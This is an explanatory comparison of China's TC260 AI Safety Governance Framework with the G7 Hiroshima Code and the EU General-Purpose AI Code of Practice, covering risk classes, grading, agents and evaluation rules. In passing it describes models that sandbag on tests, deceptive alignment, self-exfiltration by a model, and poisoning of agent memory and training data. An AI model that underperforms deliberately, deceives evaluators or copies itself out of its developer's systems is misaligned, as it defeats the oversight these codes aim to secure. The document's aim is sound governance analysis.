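# China's AI Safety Governance Framework Compared with the G7 Hiroshima Code and the EU General-Purpose AI Code

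## Which documents are being compared, and what does each one do?

China, the Group of Seven (G7) and the European Union have each published guidance on how developers of powerful AI models should handle risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from a national standards committee, which has issued a new version every September since 2024. The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025, tied to a binding law, the AI Act. In the same month, two research organisations, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for developers of the most capable models.

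The three documents have very different purposes, although writers on AI policy often mention them together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), a scientific assessment with advisers from some thirty countries, reasonably groups the EU code, version 2.0 of the Chinese framework and the G7's reporting scheme as early attempts to turn technical practices, such as model evaluation, into official expectations.

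### The four documents

The Chinese framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's standards for cybersecurity and much of AI safety. The current version of this TC260 Framework is 3.0. According to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with research institutes, companies and specialist bodies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public AI services. One of those bodies is a technical centre of the CAC, so the regulator also took part in the drafting.

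The fifth chapter of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains separate guidelines for those who develop models, build and deploy applications, run applications, or use them. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), public authorities under version 3.0 concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal.

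China's framework is not binding. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) likened version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which also has no legal force, but they expected China to turn its advice into binding standards much faster. The record they cite supports that expectation. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard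 for grading risk.

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Concordia–Shanghai framework) for frontier developers, and nobody is legally required to follow it. Concordia AI is an AI safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute that also trains models. By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues had counted at least twelve companies with a "Frontier AI Safety Framework", a document in which a developer explains how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they turn out to have dangerous abilities. None of the companies on their list is Chinese, so the Concordia–Shanghai framework is the nearest Chinese counterpart. It differs from the company frameworks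 in being a proposal that developers can adopt or ignore, rather than a developer's promise about its own conduct.

The Hiroshima Code, formally the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, is a political text from the G7 governments. Adherence is voluntary, and a company breaks no law by ignoring it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic cooperation, now runs a voluntary scheme in which developers report on how they manage risk. This reporting framework is separate from the Code and came later. Bengio and colleagues were referring to the framework when they grouped the G7's work with China's and Europe's.

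The AI Act called for the EU Code, whose full name is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), scientists and researchers coordinated almost a year of drafting with companies and civil society. The Code covers transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is optional, but a company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU and declines to sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed by early August 2025, and Meta had not.

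| Document | Author | Date | Addressed to | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 Framework | TC260, under the guidance of the CAC | 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 in September 2025, 3.0 in September 2026 | Developers, deployers, operators and users of AI, with further measures for the state | Not binding; feeds into standards, some of which bind |
| Concordia–Shanghai framework | Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | First published July 2025 | Developers of frontier models | None; a proposal by research organisations |
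| Hiroshima Code | The G7 governments | October 2023 | Organisations that develop advanced AI systems | Voluntary political code |
| EU Code | Independent experts, in a process under the EU's AI Office | July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act binds providers whether they sign or not |

### Timeline, October 2023 to September 2026

- October 2023: China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of how it thinks the world should govern AI. In the same month the G7 published the Hiroshima Code.
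- 9 September 2024: The first Chinese framework appeared, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei among them, signed a set of AI safety commitments.
- July 2025: The EU Code came out early in the month. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published their framework, and on 26 July China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is a different document from the Initiative of 2023.
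- August 2025: The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply.
- 15 September 2025: TC260 released version 2.0, with a finer classification of risks and, for the first time, principles for grading them, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reported.
- 14 September 2026: TC260 released version 3.0, which pays much more attention to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

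The 2023 Initiative is the diplomatic origin of the Chinese framework. In the opening lines of version 1.0, TC260 gave implementing the Initiative as a reason for writing the framework, and Xinhua describes versions 1.0 and 2.0 as carrying it out. The preface to version 3.0 does not mention the Initiative and gives other reasons, mainly new technical trends and the safety problems they bring.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was not written to impress foreigners, despite that origin and the official English translation TC260 publishes with each version. The CAC launched the text at its annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and the Chinese government took a different initiative to the UN General Assembly the following week. Version 3.0 also came out at Cybersecurity Week. The standards that followed version 1.0 are good evidence for Sheehan and Singer's view. If they are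 right, the framework is a better guide to what Chinese regulators will do next than a purely diplomatic paper would be.

### Models, frontiers and weights

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model released at the frontier can be well behind it a year later.

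The documents differ in which AI systems they cover. The EU Code applies to general-purpose models, with more demanding commitments for those that carry systemic risk. The G7 Code applies to "advanced AI systems". The Concordia–Shanghai framework covers only frontier AI, while the TC260 Framework covers nearly everything called AI, including robots in warehouses and operating theatres.

The phrase "systemic risk" has two meanings in this literature. In the AI Act, it means large-scale harm from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. A standard example is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the following year's edition of their assessment, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the phrase for effects on the labour market and human autonomy, and classify biological weapons under "malicious use". A comparison that matches documents by searching for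 the phrase will therefore pair passages about different risks.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. After release, the developer cannot supervise what people do with the copies. This matters especially in a comparison with China because, as The Standard notes, Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. TC260 uses the looser term "open source". In version 3.0, it warns that users can remove the safety mechanisms from such models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit safety mechanisms that only the vendor designs.

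### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the TC260 Framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security", so the translator has to choose. English speakers in this field usually use "safety" when discussing accidents and unforeseen behaviour, and "security" when discussing deliberate attacks or abuse. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out this ambiguity in a translator's note to another TC260 document.

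TC260 translates *anquan* as both "security" and "safety", sometimes within a few lines. On the cover of version 3.0, it is "security" in the committee's name (as part of "Cybersecurity") and "safety" in the title. The English text of version 1.0 refers to equal emphasis on "development and security" and, two lines later, to "AI safety risks"; the corresponding Chinese passage in version 3.0 uses *anquan* in both places. Other people's translations also vary, so English readers can find the same standard under two names. A Chinese standard for generative AI services has its own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but CSET's translator used "safety" in most places, judging that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents.

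Like *anquan*, the Chinese term for one of the framework's three classes of risk is translated in more than one way. The English contents page of version 3.0 calls this class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, so someone reading only the English could easily count four classes.

Because *anquan* is broader than the English word "safety", the framework includes risks that would look out of place in a document about AI safety in the English sense. In version 3.0, TC260 lists the danger that other countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Version 1.0 lists "ideological security" as something that AI-generated content can threaten.

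In an earlier article, Singer interpreted the December 2024 company commitments as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers largely agree on safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objected that this agreement is partly an illusion created by shared vocabulary. It cited standards that the CAC issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety, which list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the commitments had contributed to those standards.

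The objection is strong against anyone who takes the English word at face value. It is weaker against the claim that Chinese experts also worry about catastrophic risk, since a broad word can cover both political control and runaway AI. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about how Beijing ranks its concerns, and the translation of one word cannot settle that. It therefore makes sense to compare the documents risk by risk and to check what a Chinese "safety assessment" tests before treating it as equivalent to a Western one.

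### What can fairly be compared

The TC260 Framework lists the most risks of the four documents, with nearly thirty in version 2.0 alone, but the count is a poor measure of thoroughness because the documents have different purposes. The TC260 Framework is meant to provide a complete national list of risks, with advice for everyone from laboratories to ordinary users. The EU Code is meant to set commitments specific enough for a company to show a regulator that it keeps them. Another part of EU law may cover a matter missing from the EU Code, and a precise Chinese standard may supply the detail missing from a vague sentence in the TC260 Framework.

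All four documents are voluntary in some sense, but the binding law around them differs. The EU Code has the AI Act behind it, and a Chinese company that disregards the TC260 Framework must still submit a public AI service and its safety assessment to the CAC before launch, a procedure called filing. The Hiroshima Code and the Concordia–Shanghai framework have no comparable law of their own behind them. A sensible comparison of enforcement therefore includes the binding rules around each document.

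Much can still be compared. All four documents address developers of powerful general-purpose models, although TC260's also addresses many other people. They can be compared on which dangers developers should look for, how they should test for them, and what should happen when a test goes badly, as well as on whether the same work would satisfy more than one document. For the Chinese side, the answers have to come from version 3.0. Sheehan and Singer and the 2025 assessment by Bengio and colleagues describe version 2.0, which was current when they wrote, so their findings carry over only where TC260 has not changed the text.

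## How does China's AI Safety Governance Framework classify and grade risk?

TC260 has used the same method in all three versions of its framework. It classifies risks by source and proposes engineering measures against each class, such as filtering training data. It then sets out measures for the state and for organisations, such as new rules and standards, and ends with practical guidance for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. Chapters 2 to 5 of version 3.0 follow that order, and in the preface TC260 describes the core of the method as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance.

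Version 3.0 divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, such as a model's tendency to invent facts. Application risks come from using the technology badly or maliciously, for example when a criminal uses a cloned voice to get past an identity check. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses.

The same problem can appear in more than one class. Version 1.0, for example, lists biased algorithms separately from discrimination by people using AI. This is useful because a developer can correct a biased dataset but has little control over an employer who uses a sound model to discriminate.

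### Data poisoning, from risk to remedy

An attacker "poisons" a model by tampering with its training data so that the model makes mistakes. Risks are easiest to trace to their remedies in version 1.0 of TC260's framework, which ends with a table listing the remedies for each of 26 risks.

The framework classifies poisoning as an inherent risk, under data risks, and lists it in the same entry as illegal and biased training material. The table links this entry to five technical measures. Only one has much to do with poisoning: developers should use truthful, varied data from legitimate sources and promptly filter out wrong or biased data. The other four concern intellectual property, weapons-related data, personal information and cross-border transfers. The governance measure is for the state to improve its rules on data security and personal information.

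The guidance at the end of version 1.0 is more useful against an attacker. Suppose someone inserts false dosage records into the training data of a model that advises hospital doctors. Under this guidance, the developer should have secured the training environment and tested samples of the data, which might expose the false records. If they get through, the service provider should notice the odd advice through real-time monitoring and report the incident to the authorities. The developer should be able to return to an earlier version of the product, and the hospital, as a user in a key sector, should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods. Ordinary users are told only to choose products from reputable providers.

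This sequence is sensible, but TC260 doesn't specify how large the sample should be or what share of bad records would make a dataset unusable.

In version 3.0, TC260 gives poisoning its own entry and extends it beyond training data to the knowledge bases, document stores and web pages that a model consults after release, and to the stored memory of AI agents. An attacker can therefore poison a system whose training data was clean. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a lawyers' guide to agent risks, gives the example of an attacker who keeps feeding false ticket prices to an AI travel agent until it approves orders at the wrong price. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, version 3.0 also discusses poisoning through "generative engine optimisation", the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems will repeat it.

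Filtering the training data does nothing against these later attacks. TC260 has improved its description of poisoning, but even the older kind, in the training data, remains hard to test for. Three days after the launch, CNR reported that Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, had told state television that regular professional testing for contaminated training data was still lacking and urgently needed. He said the same of tests for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safety guardrails.

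### How the three versions differ

Version 1.0 had two classes of risk, inherent and application, with thirteen entries in each. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says it had three, but version 2.0 added the third class, derivative risks. The mistake is easy to make because version 1.0 already covered some of the same material, listing changes in employment and the possibility of uncontrollable AI under the "ethical risks" of applications.

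Version 2.0 therefore created its new class partly by moving existing entries, but the class also covers new concerns. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, mentions pressure on energy and resources and threats to education. TC260 added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI and, more importantly, a way of grading risks. Version 1.0 had proposed that China grade AI systems but did not explain how. Its table did not show that help with a biological weapon is a more serious risk than a badly labelled dataset.

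TC260 also rearranged the practical guidance in version 2.0. The chapter in version 1.0 addressed four groups: developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. The later versions organize the guidance by stage, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. The change is smaller than it sounds, since each stage still has an obvious person in charge. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described the move from 1.0 to 2.0 as one from a static list of risks to governance over the full life cycle, but version 1.0 already paired every risk with a remedy. Geopolitechs lists the ability to return to an earlier version of a model among the new details of 2.0, although version 1.0 already included this advice for developers.

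China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the CAC announcement that Geopolitechs translated. Xinhua names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre as the bodies that led version 3.0. OhmyNews reports that 26 organisations took part.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
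|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Grading | Proposed, with no method | Five levels, three factors | Five levels (according to OhmyNews), the same three factors |
| Guidance arranged by | Type of organisation or user | Stage of the life cycle | Stage of the life cycle |
| Main additions | | Derivative risks, grading, principles for trustworthy AI | Separate headings for agents and robots, regulatory sandboxes, agent appendix |

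Version 3.0 keeps the three classes and expands them. The inherent class has grown from thirteen entries in version 1.0 to seventeen, with new ones for flawed synthetic data and for models that depart from their instructions. TC260 has also added boxes that describe real cases, whereas the 2024 entries were abstract.

### Agents, robots and sandboxes

The most visible change in version 3.0 is that agents and robots have their own headings among the application risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explained why in an interview that China Daily excerpted and that appears more fully in Chinese in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that people in the internet era mostly carried their real-world behaviour into a virtual space, whereas an agent's actions in the virtual space now affect the physical world. He dated the change to the end of 2025, when large models moved from answering questions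 to carrying out tasks.

TC260 divides the risks of agents into four:

- Identity and permissions: an agent has more access than it should, or someone steals its credentials.
- Reasoning and planning: it misunderstands the task, or an attacker diverts it to another goal.
- Use of tools: a tool or plug-in that it calls contains something malicious.
- Memory: what it has stored is wrong, polluted or stolen.

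One of Mondaq's cases combines the first and last of these. An administrator's agent stores a login credential in its memory, and an ordinary user later persuades it to use the credential to open an unauthorised account.

Appendix 2, a risk-management framework for agents, takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. According to OhmyNews, it covers an agent's life cycle from creation to retirement. Every agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions that its task requires. A person must approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. China had already issued a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and the appendix extends the idea to the rest of the life cycle.

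OhmyNews aptly compares all this to personnel management, with hiring, delegation, sign-off and departure, but goes too far in concluding that China has redefined the agent as a member of the organisation rather than a tool. TC260 still classes agents under application risks, the category for technology that people use, and one of its five principles is that AI must always remain under human control. An agent's identity number mainly helps investigators find the person or company that set it to work.

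The controls become harder to apply when one agent calls another. A companion guide, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, advises companies not to let a subordinate agent automatically inherit all the permissions of the agent that called it. Otherwise, a chain of narrow tasks could give a minor piece of software access to the payment system.

"Embodied AI" covers robots and other machines with a physical body. TC260 lists its risks as faulty perception, physical accidents, harm from close contact with people, and failures in groups of machines. Group failures matter most for the scale of an accident, because one faulty machine or hostile participant can disrupt all the others in an automated warehouse or a fleet of connected vehicles. The entry on close contact includes emotional dependence and manipulation, so TC260 clearly has companion and care robots in mind as well as factory arms.

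Version 3.0 also promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new technology under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. Version 1.0 used "sandbox" differently, to mean an isolated computing environment for testing models. According to OhmyNews, the new sandboxes have entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. The sandboxes reflect the priorities in TC260's principles, which make innovation the "first" task and risk prevention the starting point and the goal.

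### Three factors and five levels

Classification identifies the kind of danger a company faces, and grading is meant to show how much effort that danger deserves. The principles of version 3.0 list three factors for grading: the setting in which the AI is used, its level of intelligence, and the scale of use. The Chinese list ends with a word that can mean "and so on", so other factors may also count. SESEC gives the five levels of version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Five-level grading dates from the year before version 3.0, although OhmyNews lists it among that version's new features.

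"Major" seems a fair grade for an agent that adjusts patients' medication across a large hospital chain without waiting for a doctor's approval. The setting is highly sensitive because a wrong dose can kill. The agent's level of intelligence is high in the relevant sense, because it plans and acts on its own. Its scale is also large, so a single error in its knowledge base could reach many patients before anyone noticed. If the same model only drafted summaries of staff meetings in one clinic, all three factors would be lower and a grade of "low" would suffice.

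That grade is an unofficial illustration. SESEC mentions no scores or weights for the three factors, and another assessor could reasonably call the hospital agent an extremely serious risk. It is also unclear how to weigh a dangerous setting against a small scale, as with an experimental surgical robot in a single operating theatre.

Lawyers who advise companies have found it easier to grade by what an agent can touch. Mondaq suggests four levels:

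- The lowest is for agents that only read, for example to summarise internal documents.
- The next is for agents that draft something, such as an email, which a person then submits.
- Above these are agents that use several internal systems or handle sensitive data.
- The highest is for agents that can cause major legal, financial or safety effects, through automatic payments, credit decisions or medical advice.

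Companies should set stricter approval, testing and monitoring for the two highest levels. The hospital agent would be at the highest level regardless of the number of patients. The scheme is not connected to TC260, but it gives an idea of how the official factors might look as office procedure.

TC260 expects others to do much of that work. According to OhmyNews, the framework is to be followed by national standards, then detailed rules for each industry, and finally grading by companies themselves. TC260 sought drafters for a national standard on classification and grading in September 2025, and the draft, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, opened for public comment on 15 July 2026, according to Mok (2026). It sets out the steps an organisation follows to classify an AI application. A government policy on agents from May 2026 calls for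 a separate classification and grading scheme, so a company that builds agents may eventually have to reconcile two official scales.

### Grading the use or grading the model

Other systems start with the model. One measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The EU's AI Act treats a very large amount as a sign that a model may carry systemic risk. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

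Measured capability is a more direct indicator of danger. Google DeepMind (2025) bases version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on "Critical Capability Levels". The company evaluates how close a model is to each level and applies mitigations accordingly. The levels cover misuse by people and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. This grading depends on the quality of the tests, and TC260 reports that some models deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test.

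Version 1.0 contained a hint of the same approach. TC260 proposed that China register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached a certain threshold, or that served particular industries, but it didn't specify the threshold. Of the three factors TC260 has used since, level of intelligence describes the system itself, and setting and scale describe how people use it.

According to OhmyNews, the United States looks at how powerful a model is, while China looks at what AI does. This captures the main difference, although China also considers the level of intelligence. Each approach can miss some risks. A modest model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still injure patients when a hospital relies on it too much, and a Chinese assessor would be more likely to catch this. A very capable model that has just finished training has no users or setting yet, so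 two of the three Chinese factors cannot be assessed.

Open-weight models make the second problem worse, because a copy may end up in a school or a power station without the developer's knowledge. The people who deploy the copies would have to grade each application, and some have no intention of doing so. This is a serious weakness in grading by use for a country whose developers publish so many of their models.

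### What Sheehan and Singer saw in version 2.0

Open-weight models were also one of two growing concerns that Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identified in version 2.0. They called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models. TC260 warned that defects in a base model can spread to everything others build on it, and that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models of their own.

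The first danger was less new than Sheehan and Singer suggest. Version 1.0 already listed the risk of security flaws passing from foundation models to the products built on them, though it did not single out open models. The warning about criminals was new. They rightly found the proposed remedy "unsatisfying", since it amounted to assessing the spread of flaws more thoroughly, which does not stop anyone who wants a malicious model.

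Their other theme was loss of control. Version 1.0 had covered this in a single speculative entry at the end of the list. Version 2.0 put human control first among its new principles for trustworthy AI and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer noted that Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote an expert explanation of version 2.0, considered the attention to extreme risks one of its most important changes.

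They cautioned that a list of risks does not show which ones the Communist Party would spend money or political effort on. They thought China still gave development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice, and lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier models. Even so, they believed the technical detail might add substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic.

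Version 3.0 supports their reading of the trend. It now lists the removal of safety mechanisms from open models among the first inherent risks. China Daily's excerpts from the Wen interview mention a call for stronger management of the open-source ecosystem. Uncontrolled behaviour by agents is the only danger that TC260 describes as prominent in its principles. The committee also wants research towards shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. The question of priorities that Sheehan and Singer raised remains open, since the list of risks has grown longer and innovation still comes first.

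### Does the framework set any measurable limits?

TC260 has arguably produced a long list of risks without setting a point at which anyone must stop. Version 1.0 supports this criticism, as it calls for "timely" filtering and "prompt" reporting and gives no value for its one threshold. The grading system in version 2.0 was supposed to help, but Sheehan and Singer found it high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

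贾, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, also called existing schemes for classifying and grading the risks of large language models fragmented. They proposed a standard card for recording each risk, which AI and human experts would fill in together from real incidents. They then mapped the risks as high, medium or low using a modified version of DREAD, a software security method that rates threats by factors such as the damage they do and how many people they affect. Such scores still depend on judgement, but assessors have to show how they reached a grade.

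A good test of a manual is whether two competent people who follow it will reach the same answer. Admirers of the framework tend instead to describe the newest version as the practical one. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that version 2.0 had turned a declaration into an "operational manual". A year later, OhmyNews called version 3.0 the practical manual and compared 2.0 to a map legend.

By that test, version 3.0 has made progress with agents. An auditor can check whether an agent has its own identity, whether a person approved a large payment, and whether the company revoked a retired agent's credentials. These checks have yes-or-no answers and don't need a numerical threshold. Regulators could turn them into binding requirements without having to add much.

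It has made much less for the underlying models. The entries on deceptive or disobedient behaviour describe cases of what has gone wrong elsewhere, but set no level at which a developer should halt training or withhold a release. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, told CNR that testing should change as the technology does, and that companies' own assessments should be combined with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. These comments cover who should test and how often, but not what counts as a failure.

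The best defence of TC260 is that such limits belong in standards rather than in the framework. The draft standard of July 2026 may well give the five levels the precision they lack, but its title limits it to AI applications. A developer deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release would need a limit for the model itself.

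## What do the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code ask of a developer?

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU Code have to set limits for their own models and disclose them to a regulator. The Hiroshima Code lists what the G7 governments think a responsible developer should do, but has no equivalent requirement. It leaves the details to companies and to whatever rules each country adopts later.

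### The eleven actions of the Hiroshima Code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and lists eleven actions. Companies, universities and public bodies can endorse it.

| Subject | Actions | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1, 2 | Test systems before release, partly through independent outsiders, and watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards |
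| Public reporting | 3 | Publish a transparency report on every significant new release |
| Information sharing | 4 | Share evaluation reports, known dangers and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers |
| Risk policies | 5 | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, and train staff to follow them |
| Security | 6 | Protect model weights, servers and datasets against intruders and insiders |
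| Provenance | 7 | Mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible |
| Research and priorities | 8, 9 | Invest in safety research, and build AI for problems such as climate change and global health |
| Standards | 10 | Help to develop international technical standards and use them |
| Data | 11 | Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property |

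Under action 1 of the Hiroshima Code, developers should test a system at several points in its life, especially before release, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They should also keep records of datasets and decisions so that someone can trace a fault to its origin. Under action 3, the public report on a new system should include the red-teaming results.

The Hiroshima Code varies in how strongly it words its actions. It states that developers "should" publish reports, but only encourages them to adopt safeguards for privacy and copyright. Phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify most of the actions.

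The Hiroshima Code comes closest to a prohibition in its introduction, which says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The G7 calls such systems "not acceptable" but gives no method for deciding when a risk is substantial.

### What companies report to the OECD

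The G7 promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it. The OECD built the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework for this purpose and launched it in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study of the first round by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The sections broadly follow the Code, from identifying risks to marking AI-generated content.

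Most questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* call for an explanation. The first ones cover how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, and the next cover how it finds those risks and tests whether a model is ready to leave development. A few, such as whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, need only a yes or no.

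Participants must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate, and report again at least once a year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the organisation is from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. Organisations now answer different questions depending on whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and the new version also covers AI agents. More than fifty organisations had pledged to use it by the launch, according to the OECD (2026). The underlying Code is still the 2023 version, although the G7 called it a "living document" that it would review and update.

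By late November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reported in both years. No organisation gave China as its country. Some are far from frontier AI development, such as a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI had pledged to use the new version, but none had a 2026 report on the list.

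### The three chapters of the EU Code

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

The transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider documents its model. Companies that build products on the model receive the information they need, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request the documentation. The copyright chapter requires a provider to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the provider must recognise and respect any reservation of rights by copyright holders. A newspaper, for example, can reserve its rights to keep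 its articles out of training data.

The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities. As a shortcut, it presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A chip performing a quadrillion of them per second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

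The EU Code says that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. CSET describes a somewhat stronger "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company that adheres to the Code also complies with the Act.

In September 2026, the Commission's page showed no changes to the EU Code's text since July 2025. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure they apply the Code consistently.

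### One risk, from framework to Model Report

The safety chapter fills forty pages and has ten commitments. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) arranges the central ones as a cycle, which a company completes before release and repeats when something important changes. Suppose a company is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Both banks trying to protect their systems and an extortion gang trying to break into them would pay to use it.

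The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework that covers all its models. The framework defines levels of danger, called systemic risk tiers, and describes the protections the company would need at each. It also estimates when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier that any of them has already reached. Each signatory writes its own tiers. For cyberattacks, for example, a low tier might be a model that helps a beginner use known hacking tools, and a high one might be a model that breaks into well-defended networks by itself. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it.

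The company must next identify the risks. Cyber offence is one of four that every signatory has to assess, so the company cannot dismiss it as irrelevant. It must also look for further systemic risks and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm. In one scenario, the gang might use the model to find a flaw in patient-record software and then attack hundreds of hospitals in the same week.

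The company begins its analysis with information from outside the model, such as incident databases and expert interviews, and then tests the model. The rules for these tests are probably the most useful part of the chapter, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. If the attackers would connect the model to hacking tools, the testers must do so too. They must also guard against "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

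Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of these evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than another that has already qualified as safe, or the company searched early and could not appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The company uses the scenarios and test results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It can express these estimates as percentages and sums in euros, or in words such as "moderate" and "critical". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, this goes beyond usual practice, in which developers compare test results with a capability threshold without estimating the risk itself.

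The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with its risk tiers. The tiers for cyber offence must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed an ability and users may find ways around the safeguards. It may therefore have to treat a model that scores just below a tier as having reached it.

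If the model reaches a tier that calls for more protection, the company could train it to refuse requests for attack code, filter what users type, or reserve the full version for vetted security researchers. These measures must hold up against attempts to defeat them.

The company must also protect the model's parameters, since a thief could run the model without the filters. At a minimum, its security must aim to stop a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft. The company must also guard against insiders, including a model that might copy itself out of the company's systems.

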